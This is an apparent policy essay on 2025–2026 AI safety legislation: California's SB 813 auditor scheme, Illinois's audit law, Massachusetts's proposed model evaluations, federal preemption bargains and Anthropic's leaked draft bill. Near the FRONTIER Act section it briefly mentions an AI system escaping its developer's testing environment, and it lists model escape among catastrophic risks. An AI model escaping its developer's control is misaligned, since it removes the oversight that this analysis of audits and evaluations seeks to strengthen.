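Some AI companies have accepted outside auditors, but the trade associations that opposed a state regulator in 2024 have mostly opposed private auditors too. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic supported an Illinois law that requires yearly audits, which California had dropped from SB 53 the year before. But when the Massachusetts Senate proposed to also require outside testing of the models themselves every four months, OpenAI and Google objected, while Anthropic backed the proposal.

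### Who checks what

The original version of SB 1047 would have created a state division to oversee developers' safety plans. Alternatively, government can set criteria for private bodies that assess the developers. California calls such a body an independent verification organisation. Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813, argued that private experts could update their methods as the technology changed. It also expected companies to compete for a respected assessor's approval, in a "race to the top".

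SB 1047 is one reason to doubt that private auditors win opponents over. The bill's final version dropped the state division but kept the requirement for a private auditor, and the Chamber of Commerce still opposed it.

An outsider can audit a company's procedures or test its models. Suppose a developer's safety framework promises to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scores too high. An auditor would check that the company ran the test and acted on the result. An evaluator would test the model independently, and might conclude that the company's test was too easy to pass. A company could pass every audit by following a weak framework.

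The table compares three schemes from 2026. It draws on the text of California's law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a California committee's summary of the Illinois law in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), and the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026).

| | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 | Massachusetts Senate proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must large developers take part? | No | Yes | Yes |
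| What outsiders assess | Risks of AI systems and models | Whether the developer follows the law and its own framework | Compliance, plus the risks of the models |
| How often | No set interval | Every year | Compliance every year, models at least every 120 days |
| What they report | Their methods and funding, to the state | Their findings; the developer publishes a summary | Their findings; evaluators publish their own reports |

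### How SB 813 lost its safe harbour

In March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text of SB 813, a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep records, with a plan for private bodies, designated by the attorney general, to certify AI models and applications. A defendant sued over an injury or property damage could have defeated the claim by showing that the model had a certificate at the time, unless the defendant had caused the harm intentionally.

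Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee called this "near total immunity". In their hypothetical example, a company puts certified self-driving software on the road despite noticing serious safety problems, and a pedestrian dies as a result. The pedestrian's family could have recovered nothing from the company or the software's developer.

McNerney weakened this safe harbour and then removed it, as the versions collected by CalMatters show:

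- 26 March 2025: a certificate is a complete defence unless the harm was intentional.
- 1 May 2025: a certificate only creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, and a victim can overcome it with evidence.
- 5 January 2026: the presumption is gone.
- 2 July 2026: an audit is relevant evidence in court but does not settle the case.

Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents trial lawyers, told the committee in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company had met industry standards. If that is right, the July clause adds little to existing law.

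The bill had stalled in a Senate committee in May 2025 and moved again only after the safe harbour was removed. By then McNerney had added a state commission to choose the private assessors, and in June 2026 he also gave it the job of writing AI safety standards. Assembly staff thought this would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year. On 24 August he deleted the commission and its standards, perhaps as much to save money as to satisfy opponents.

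Newsom signed what remained of the bill on 9 September 2026. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria for designating assessors and procedures for suspending them by January 2028, but it does not require any developer to hire an assessor.

### Who changed position on SB 813

The positions below come from CalMatters and, for January 2026, from the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

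| | April 2025: complete defence in court | January 2026: no safe harbour | July 2026: commission sets standards | 30 August 2026: final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Chamber of Commerce | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose unless amended | Not listed |
| TechNet | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose | Not listed |
| Chamber of Progress | Oppose | Oppose | Not listed | Not listed |
| Consumer Attorneys and three advocacy groups | Oppose | Oppose | Not listed | Not listed |
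| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Not listed | Oppose | Not listed | Not listed |
| Encode | Not listed | Not listed | Support if amended | Support |
| Anthropic | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Support |
| Business Software Alliance | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Oppose |

The safe harbour did not win over the industry. Even when it was strongest, the bill's only registered supporters were Fathom and 21 individuals, and three technology or business associations opposed it. TechNet wanted California to rely on established international standards bodies. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that the attorney general's office had the technical expertise to choose certifiers. In January, after the safe harbour was gone, TechNet also complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives", although it had opposed the earlier version, which offered a very large incentive.

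The safe harbour created opponents among consumer advocates. Three groups warned that a developer could escape liability if its certified, armed drone accidentally brought down an airliner, and they urged McNerney to remove the protection. They were still listed as opponents 18 days after he removed it, although they may not have had time to update their positions. By July they were no longer listed. They had also objected to giving public authority to private bodies, so the plan for a state commission to write the standards may have mattered to them too.

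The Chamber's apparent softening between January and July may not be real, because Senate staff have recorded "oppose unless amended" as plain opposition on other bills. The change is clearer for Encode, an advocacy group. It had asked for the legislature to choose some of the commissioners, and McNerney let legislators choose two of the seven. But by the time Encode registered full support, the bill no longer included the commission.

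Absence from the August list means very little. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, wrote in support of the bill in June and is also missing, though nothing suggests it has changed its position. The list probably covers only positions on the rewritten text.

Anthropic told legislators that designating assessors was a "simple but important step" and that more work was needed to make developers submit to independent evaluation. OpenAI endorsed the bill in September, after the legislature passed it. The law doesn't require either company to do anything, so their support is weak evidence of what they would accept from a compulsory scheme.

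The rewriting had a more visible effect on legislators. Seven senators voted against the bill in January and none did in August.

### The companion bill and the software companies

Newsom signed AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, on the same day. The law creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). The registry must open by January 2029, a year after the deadline for SB 813's criteria.

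The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed both bills. In April 2025 it had sent only a letter of concern about AB 1405, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), but by August it opposed the bill. Its *BSA Letter to California’s Senate Appropriations Committee Regarding AB 1405* (2025) gave three reasons: AI auditing was immature, the bill would cut short the development of global standards, and impact assessments, in which a company examines its own system, would work better.

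A year later, the amendments of 24 August removed the commission and the state standards from SB 813 and made clear that audits were voluntary. Business Software Alliance (2026) welcomed these changes the next day but still opposed the bill. It argued that if courts could consider audits, companies would feel pressure to buy them defensively. It suggested a clause to stop anyone from using the lack of an audit as independent proof of negligence. Under the final law, failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability, but the law contains no such protection for a company that skips the audit.

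The Business Software Alliance said that California should decide which uses of AI need outside checks before it designates anyone to carry them out. The Chamber, TechNet and two other associations had opposed AB 1405 partly because the field of AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and had no proper standards for auditors' conduct. Legislators who accepted both arguments would have to wait for qualified auditors before requiring audits, but could not define who qualifies until they had required audits.

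TechNet in 2025 and the Business Software Alliance in 2026 both asked California to build instead on the work of international standards bodies, one of which has already published more than 20 AI standards. A bill that accepted any auditor accredited under such standards would test whether the lack of international standards is the associations' real objection.

The Business Software Alliance did not speak for all its members, since OpenAI endorsed SB 813 within weeks of the association's letter against it.

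### Illinois required what California had dropped

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Edinger (2026) writes in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* that it had "broad support" in the legislature. The law largely follows SB 53, but it also requires developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year.

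The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs. It must report any significant departure from the law's requirements, assess the company's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the audit reports.

Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that legislators had added an audit requirement to SB 53 despite the industry's objections. The legislators later dropped it, and they also removed audit clauses from bills on companion chatbots and AI in health care.

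OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill. Their support is the best evidence that AI companies will back a compulsory role for private auditors. It does not show that they prefer auditors to a regulator, because the bill did not offer a choice between the two.

The duty is also fairly mild. An auditor in Illinois checks whether a company has complied with the law and kept promises it wrote itself. The fee is unlikely to matter much to a business with revenue above $500 million. An audit could still embarrass the company, which must publish a summary of the findings.

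OpenAI probably moved further than Anthropic to reach this position. It had tried to weaken California's requirements when SB 53 still included mandatory audits. Anthropic had written in 2024 that the law would probably require third-party testing eventually, but that nobody yet knew what the tests should be.

By June 2026, Anthropic wanted much more than Illinois required. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory tests by qualified third parties and a power to block the release of models that failed. He based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, the government agency that certifies aircraft. Anthropic, at least, wanted private assessors to supplement a strong regulator rather than replace it.

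### Massachusetts and the limit of support

Early versions of the Massachusetts proposal did not include testing every four months. Senator Barry Finegold's first bill would have required yearly safety assessments and third-party audits, according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. Senator Mike Moore's *Massachusetts Senate Committee Advances Five AI Regulation Bills* (2025) explained that a Senate committee replaced that bill in October 2025 with a draft modelled on California's new law. By then, the California law had no audit requirement.

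The 120-day interval came from an amendment to a large economic development bill, which the Senate passed in July 2026. The amendment would require large developers to publish a report on their models' risks at least every 180 days, hire an outside evaluator within 30 days of each report, and get an evaluation at least every 120 days.

Evaluators would have access to the company's most capable models and could question its staff about them. They would publish their own assessment and say whether they disagreed with the company's. The state could not halt development, whatever the evaluators found, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Split as Massachusetts Pushes Nation’s Toughest AI Safety Rules* (2026).

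Anthropic had little reason to object, and legislators did not have to win it over with a concession, because the amendment adopts much of the company's own policy proposal from June. Anthropic had wanted evaluators to judge whether a developer's risk report was adequate and rigorous and whether its redactions were appropriate, and to say whether they disagreed with the report's main claims. The amendment lists the same tasks in nearly the same words.

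OpenAI wrote to the negotiators and to Finegold on 18 and 19 August, urging Massachusetts to copy Illinois, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). The Information reported in *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* that Google also opposed the proposal.

It is hard to tell which feature OpenAI minded most, because the Massachusetts text differs from the Illinois law in several ways. In Massachusetts, outsiders would test models as well as procedures, do so more often, apply their own methods and publish their own conclusions. If frequency had been the only problem, OpenAI could have asked for yearly tests of its models. Instead it recommended the Illinois law, which does not require outside tests of models. That suggests OpenAI did not want a compulsory outside judgement of its models, though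 pointing to an existing law is also a convenient way to start bargaining.

On 5 September, a conference committee, in which members of both chambers negotiate a common text, had not yet decided whether to keep the proposal.

### Would paid auditors be lenient?

In 2025 the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff warned that SB 813 could create a "race to the bottom". Certifiers would depend on developers for business, so they would have a reason to lower their standards.

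Suppose a certificate saves a developer $50 million in expected damages (the numbers here are invented). A strict certifier would approve the developer's model 60% of the time and a lenient one 95% of the time, and each charges $1 million. Hiring the strict certifier is worth $29 million to the developer on average and hiring the lenient one is worth $46.5 million, so the developer hires the lenient one.

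Fathom's race to the top can happen only if a lenient certificate is worth much less than a strict one. If customers and courts distrusted the lenient certifier enough to cut its certificate's value to $25 million, hiring that certifier would be worth only $22.75 million, and the developer would choose the strict certifier.

Under SB 813's original text, every certificate gave the same protection, so courts could not have made this distinction. Now a judge or jury can give less weight to a careless audit. Removing the safe harbour may therefore have done more to discourage leniency than any of the auditor rules McNerney added.

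Licensing helps if the agency can find out which assessors are lenient. California's agency must have procedures for suspending an assessor over conflicts of interest, poor records or failure to follow appropriate standards. But each assessor's yearly report to the state covers its methods, governance and funding, and need not include results. The 2025 text would have required certifiers to report their overall results and the fixes they had ordered. Without that information, officials may struggle to notice an assessor that approves everybody.

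A shortage of assessors could also make officials reluctant to suspend one. Fathom told Senate staff in 2025 that only a handful of organisations were likely to qualify as certifiers and that it was one of them, so it was promoting a market in which it might compete. BABL AI, which sells AI audits, had a similar interest when it supported AB 1405 (Werner, 2025, *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*).

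The California law and the Massachusetts proposal forbid fees that depend on the result of an assessment. This stops a developer from paying only for a favourable report, but it can still hire a different auditor next time.

California's rule on assessors' financial ties became weaker in the bill's last week. The 24 August text barred assessors from depending financially on the companies they assessed. Two days later, McNerney removed financial dependence from that rule and allowed assessors to accept payment at market rates. The agency must still consider whether an assessor keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgement, but an assessor that earns most of its income from one developer may no longer automatically fail the independence test.

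Massachusetts would keep the ban on financial dependence and make evaluators tell the attorney general who funds them. Its text also provides for a pooled fund that could replace developers' fees. Developers would still choose their own evaluators, so a strict evaluator could lose work. Having the state assign evaluators would remove that pressure to be lenient, but neither the Massachusetts text nor California's law provides for it.

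Publication may be a better safeguard than licensing or payment rules. Under the Massachusetts proposal, the lead evaluator would sign a public report, and other experts could criticise its reasoning. The attorney general could also rate evaluators, partly on their record of finding serious risks. An evaluator with a reputation for leniency would then be less useful to a developer that wanted to reassure the public. In Illinois, the public sees only the developer's summary of the audit, and OpenAI asked Massachusetts to adopt the same arrangement.

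## Does the promise of uniform rules buy support?

When OpenAI asked Massachusetts to copy Illinois, it was partly asking for uniformity. Companies have complained about a "patchwork" of state laws, and legislators have offered two remedies. New York rewrote its bill to match California's, and OpenAI and Anthropic then spoke in favour of it. Proposals in Congress to displace state laws have been less well received. They attracted Republicans who wanted to restrain the states but drove away Democrats, unions and consumer groups. At least one consumer group switched to support after the sponsors reduced the number of state laws that would be displaced.

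### Copying and preemption

States can make their laws uniform by copying one another, or Congress can do it by preempting them. Copying doesn't require Congress to act, but states don't have to keep their laws the same. A state that copies California this year can amend its law next year, and another state can add its own duty. Preemption prevents such changes, which is why companies like it and many safety groups fear it. It would also stop states from passing stronger laws as the risks grew.

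A company has less reason to want federal preemption when states copy one another's laws closely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that complying with one state's law costs a company 20 a year and each differing law elsewhere adds 5. If the company expects six more states to act, it faces a cost of 50 and should accept a federal law that costs 40 and replaces all the state laws. If the six states copy the first law closely, each might add only 1, for a total of 26, and the company has no reason to accept the federal law. Close copying can therefore make a strict federal law harder to sell to industry, unless companies also expect the states to toughen their laws later.

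### New York rewrites its bill

New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, was much stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025 than the law that eventually replaced it. Anthropic took no official position on the bill at the time, but its co-founder Jack Clark worried publicly that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies.

In December Governor Hochul proposed replacing almost all of the bill's text with that of California's law. The sponsors negotiated, and she signed the bill that month on the understanding that legislators would pass the agreed changes in the new year. She presented the result as a common benchmark for the country's leading technology states. The table shows what the sponsors lost and kept. Its description of the final law is based partly on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*,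 which compares the state laws with a later federal draft.

| | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, as rewritten | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
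| Must harm occur before a report is due? | No, evidence of increased risk is enough | Usually | Usually |

The sponsors also gained a role for New York's Department of Financial Services that has no equivalent in California. The department can write some rules under the law, and large developers must keep it informed about who owns them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed New York's signed law while asking for a federal one. This was a real shift for Anthropic, whose co-founder had criticized the bill in June. But uniformity may not have been the reason, because the rewrite also removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%. A company that cared only about cost would have welcomed those changes even if the law had not resembled California's.

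The bill's loudest opponents did not follow. A political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman kept campaigning against Bores.

Illinois's SB 315 is a partial test of whether companies insist on matching laws. Besides the yearly audit, it has a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, like New York's. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it anyway, probably because a company can meet both Illinois's and California's requirements. For example, a company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.

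### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI wants states to adopt matching AI safety laws until these work as a national standard, with or without Congress. It calls this strategy "reverse federalism". Usually, Congress sets a national standard and the states fit their laws around it. A developer that sells the same model across the country is unlikely to run a separate safety programme for each state, so a few large states with the same law could set its practice everywhere.

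A clear weakness of the plan is that somebody has to choose the law that the others copy. OpenAI has asked for consistency throughout, but its own choice has changed, and the duties it wanted states to adopt have become considerably stricter. In August 2025 it wanted California to accept the European code or a federal agreement as compliance. In April 2026 it promoted SB 3444, the Illinois bill with the liability shield, as a step towards consistent rules. By that August it was recommending SB 315 to Massachusetts.

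OpenAI opposed a stronger AI safety bill in Massachusetts by arguing that state laws should match, treating the Illinois law as a model to copy. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state government relations, praised the same bill because it "raises the bar on AI safety". The safety groups Encode and Secure AI Project sided with Anthropic because they saw the Illinois law as a minimum that the next state could build on.

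OpenAI has also sought stricter rules. It asked California that same month to extend SB 53 to models still in training. But uniformity is easily lost when it depends on states copying each other's laws. If California agreed to the request, its law would no longer match those of New York and Illinois until they changed theirs too.

### Preemption with nothing in exchange

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and systems, but not laws that made AI easier to adopt. The bill offered companies relief from state laws without offering people worried about AI any federal rules in return.

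Two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, tried to save the moratorium by shortening it to five years and adding exceptions for subjects such as child safety. These concessions did not keep Blackburn's support. She abandoned the compromise and led the effort to remove the moratorium, which the Senate did on 1 July by a vote of 99 to 1. Opposition was weaker than that count suggests, because Cruz and others who had wanted the moratorium also voted to remove it after the deal collapsed.

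That autumn, Republican leaders in the House tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Members of both parties objected, and the leaders gave up in early December. President Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override state laws by itself, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act the following week.

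The White House made a more detailed proposal in early 2026. It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that imposed "undue burdens" but to let states keep their general laws on child protection, fraud and consumer rights, Biometric Update reported. States would have lost the power to regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". The exceptions gave child-safety and consumer groups less to fear, but the proposal was still a loss for anyone worried about catastrophic risk, which arises largely during development.

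### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a different kind of offer on 4 June 2026. Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have frozen some state laws for three years. In exchange, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire a federally licensed auditor every six months. Fines could have reached $1 million for each day of a violation.

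In *Congress Should Do Something*, an essay for the think tank LawAI, Bullock (2026) described how far each sponsor had moved. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, which put essentially nothing in place of the state laws, but he now accepted substantial federal duties. Trahan had favoured more oversight and now accepted broad preemption. She said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her, so the bargain's terms alone may not have been enough to persuade her.

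The draft won over few people. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) listed labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats among its early opponents. The House Democrats' AI commission said the draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment". On the day of the draft's release, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group had complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

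Bullock thought the federal half of the bargain was the best anyone had proposed. State laws tell auditors to follow accepted standards, but AI has few. The draft would have let a federal agency write standards, license auditors and revoke the licences of bad ones. It would also have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. Bullock noted that Elon Musk's xAI could comply with SB 53 with a bare outline. He still concluded that the draft would do more harm than good because of its preemption clause.

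The clause covered any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, and it defined development to include training, fine-tuning and testing before release. A state law requiring chatbots to refuse certain conversations with children appears to regulate a product, but if a company can comply only by retraining its model, a court might decide that the law regulates development. Bullock cited a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California limit on meat sales because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which the state had no power to do.

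The sponsors expected the clause to reach beyond catastrophic risk. Lori Trahan's office (2026) said the clause would also displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of another requiring watermarks on AI-generated media. This gave groups with no particular interest in frontier safety a reason to oppose the bill.

Bullock was more worried that the freeze would block the stronger laws he expected states to pass between 2027 and 2029. Its time limit offered some protection, but it also made the bargain less valuable to companies, which would still have had the federal duties after the relief from state law expired.

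He also predicted that if the sponsors limited preemption to the subjects the federal rules covered, an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would probably support the bill or become neutral. He thought some other opponents, including child-safety advocates, would probably do the same.

### A narrower clause wins some critics over

Obernolte and Lori Trahan tested that prediction in July, when they introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office said the bill would preempt state laws only on the catastrophic-risk issues that the federal framework addressed. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI. Federal law would still override California's SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois.

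Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that works on technology policy, objected to the preemption clause in the June draft. Trahan's office says that the narrower clause answered the group's main concern and that the group now backs the bill. This is one of the clearer cases in the debate of a group changing sides, because the same group judged two versions of the proposal, published about seven weeks apart, and the clause it had objected to changed in between. Trahan's office has an interest in publicizing the change, but inventing a named group's endorsement would be risky.

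Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, also had concerns about the first draft. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Purser called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, changed its position less. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it still objected to preemption and complained that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. Bullock's prediction was therefore partly right.

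Besides shrinking the preemption clause, the sponsors added safety requirements. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt, a duty California's legislators had dropped from SB 53. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year. Licensed auditors would judge whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh it. An auditor could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet that standard.

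Smaller frontier developers also got a concession. The June version would have required a licensed auditor for any developer with revenue above $500 million. The July version would have required one only for developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending would have faced a simpler yearly check of whether they followed their own frameworks.

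News of an AI system escaping its developer's testing environment may also have made critics of the June draft keener on federal action, regardless of the changes to the bill's text. The news broke in the same week that the sponsors introduced the bill, and one supporter cited the escape in a press release from Lori Trahan's office. But Public Knowledge's stated reason concerned the clause, which had changed in the way the group wanted.

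The narrower preemption does not fix a weakness in the revised bill's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, which officials could raise but could not lower as training became more efficient. If courts decided that the bill also stopped states from regulating the catastrophic risks of models below the threshold, neither federal nor state law would cover those risks.

### The Senate negotiations

Senators worked on their own version in September. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, negotiated with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cited a Reuters report that the bill would also override state AI laws.

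For a few weeks this looked like the most promising route. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said no other bill had a chance of passing before 2027. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models, and the negotiators disagreed over who would run the tests. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

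Anthropic may have contributed to the delay. Newsquawk (2026), a financial news feed, relayed a report by the political news outlet Punchbowl that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with the company put their agreement on hold. The account relies on unnamed sources and does not specify which terms Anthropic disliked.

### Anthropic's draft loses its allies

In June, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). The company also wanted governments to be able to block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had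 been showing to congressional offices. A spokesperson told Politico that the draft represented the June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Safety groups thought the draft fell well short of them.

The draft set strict conditions for blocking a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal court to block the model.

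The word "imminent" could matter a great deal. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon and that the model's safeguards are easy to remove. If officials know of no planned attack, a judge might decide that the danger is serious but not imminent.

Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would also have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

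The table compares the three House-style texts on the points that mattered most to safety groups.

| | Great American AI Act, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Any that specifically regulate model development, for three years | Those on catastrophic risks that the bill itself covers | Those on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
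| State power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Not singled out | Not singled out | Removed from legislatures and courts |
| Outside evaluators | Need a federal licence | Need a federal licence to assess the largest developers | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Can officials set standards for evaluators? | Yes | Yes | No |

Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Bullock objected that unlicensed auditors would compete to be the least demanding. Purser, who had praised the FRONTIER Act, argued that a law that overrides state safety rules should at least create a federal system that could change with the technology. Hashim acknowledged that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including companies' security and the risks of automating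 AI research.

None of these critics had endorsed the draft, so they did not change sides on it. But Encode opposed it even though it had supported SB 53 alongside Anthropic and was still Anthropic's ally in Massachusetts. The draft did not publicly win over any company or association that had opposed earlier bills.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the criticism in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He promised to rewrite the preemption language, which he called "not precise enough", to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. He was open to reconsidering the risk thresholds, which came from California's law. He promised only further discussion of the blocking procedure, saying that the power to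 halt a model was substantial and could be abused.

Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse. In June, Commerce had used export controls to force it to withdraw its Fable 5 model, and Bullock, who is no defender of the industry, criticised the lack of due process. Mowshowitz accepted that abuse was a real danger, but he wanted the government to be able to block a model without first winning a full argument, and the company to be able to challenge the order quickly. The quick challenge would protect the company from a lasting abuse of power. Cimino had compared the draft with the rules for workplace emergencies. Mowshowitz replied that in those cases officials can get a temporary court order before the employer is notified, and that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo.

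Anthropic distanced itself further from the draft on 7 December, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had not read it and that his staff had gone beyond their task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

### Whom preemption persuades

Hashim noted that Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would displace mostly the same state laws, yet safety groups received them very differently. The difference is probably due in large part to what each bill offered in exchange. The FRONTIER Act provided for licensed auditors and standards that officials could update. Anthropic's draft had neither, and it also took away a power that states already had. Safety groups had also come to expect more after a summer of AI incidents, so a bill that might have pleased them in June looked weak by October.

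There is little evidence that the promise of federal preemption has turned corporate opponents of safety duties into supporters. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the laws in New York and Illinois without any federal promise to override other states' rules. They would still like such a promise, and it might lead them to accept stricter duties, but Congress has not yet voted on a bill that offers this trade.

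Preemption has most clearly won support among Republicans in Congress. Obernolte moved from a moratorium with no safety rules to a bill with licensed auditors, and Cimino said that some members were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not restrain regulation. A sponsor who needs those members' votes may have to offer preemption even if every company would accept the bill without it.

Broad preemption has lost more support than it has gained. It failed in the Senate and again in the defence bill, and it united unions, consumer advocates and many Democrats against the Great American AI Act. A narrow clause tied to strong federal duties has done better. It won over Public Knowledge and softened other critics' opposition while keeping Obernolte's support, but that was not enough to get a federal law through Congress by early December 2026.

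Delaying a federal deal changes what each side will accept. Each time a state adds a duty of its own, preemption becomes worth more to companies, so they should be willing to concede more to get it. But safety groups then have more state protections to lose and more reason to expect others, so they will ask for a stronger federal law in return.

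## Do voluntary codes bring companies in, and do they stay?

Most of the leading Western AI developers signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice in 2025, and no large signatory had left by September 2026. Their signatures are weak evidence that they support regulation, because the EU's AI Act binds them whether or not they sign, and the code is one way to comply. Voluntary commitments that aren't tied to any law are even weaker evidence. Google, Meta and OpenAI made safety commitments at the White House in 2023, then criticised or opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, a year later.

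### Three governments propose a code

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act focused on risky uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. In June 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that many AI products run on. National governments had to agree to the change, and that November France, Germany and Italy resisted it.

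France, Germany and Italy argued that the danger lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. They wanted developers to follow a code of conduct and publish data sheets describing their models, the intended uses and the results of bias studies. Developers would face sanctions only after repeated breaches. Signing the code would be voluntary, but companies that signed would have to follow it, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. A Parliament official called their paper "a declaration of war" in Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023).

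The governments also had young companies to protect. Fortune (2023) pointed to Germany's enthusiasm for Aleph Alpha, a model developer backed by SAP and Bosch, and to the French start-up Mistral. In a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared foundation models to the programming language C. He said governments ban malware but do not regulate C, even though people can write malware in it. Unlike C, however, a capable model might teach a novice how to attack a power grid.

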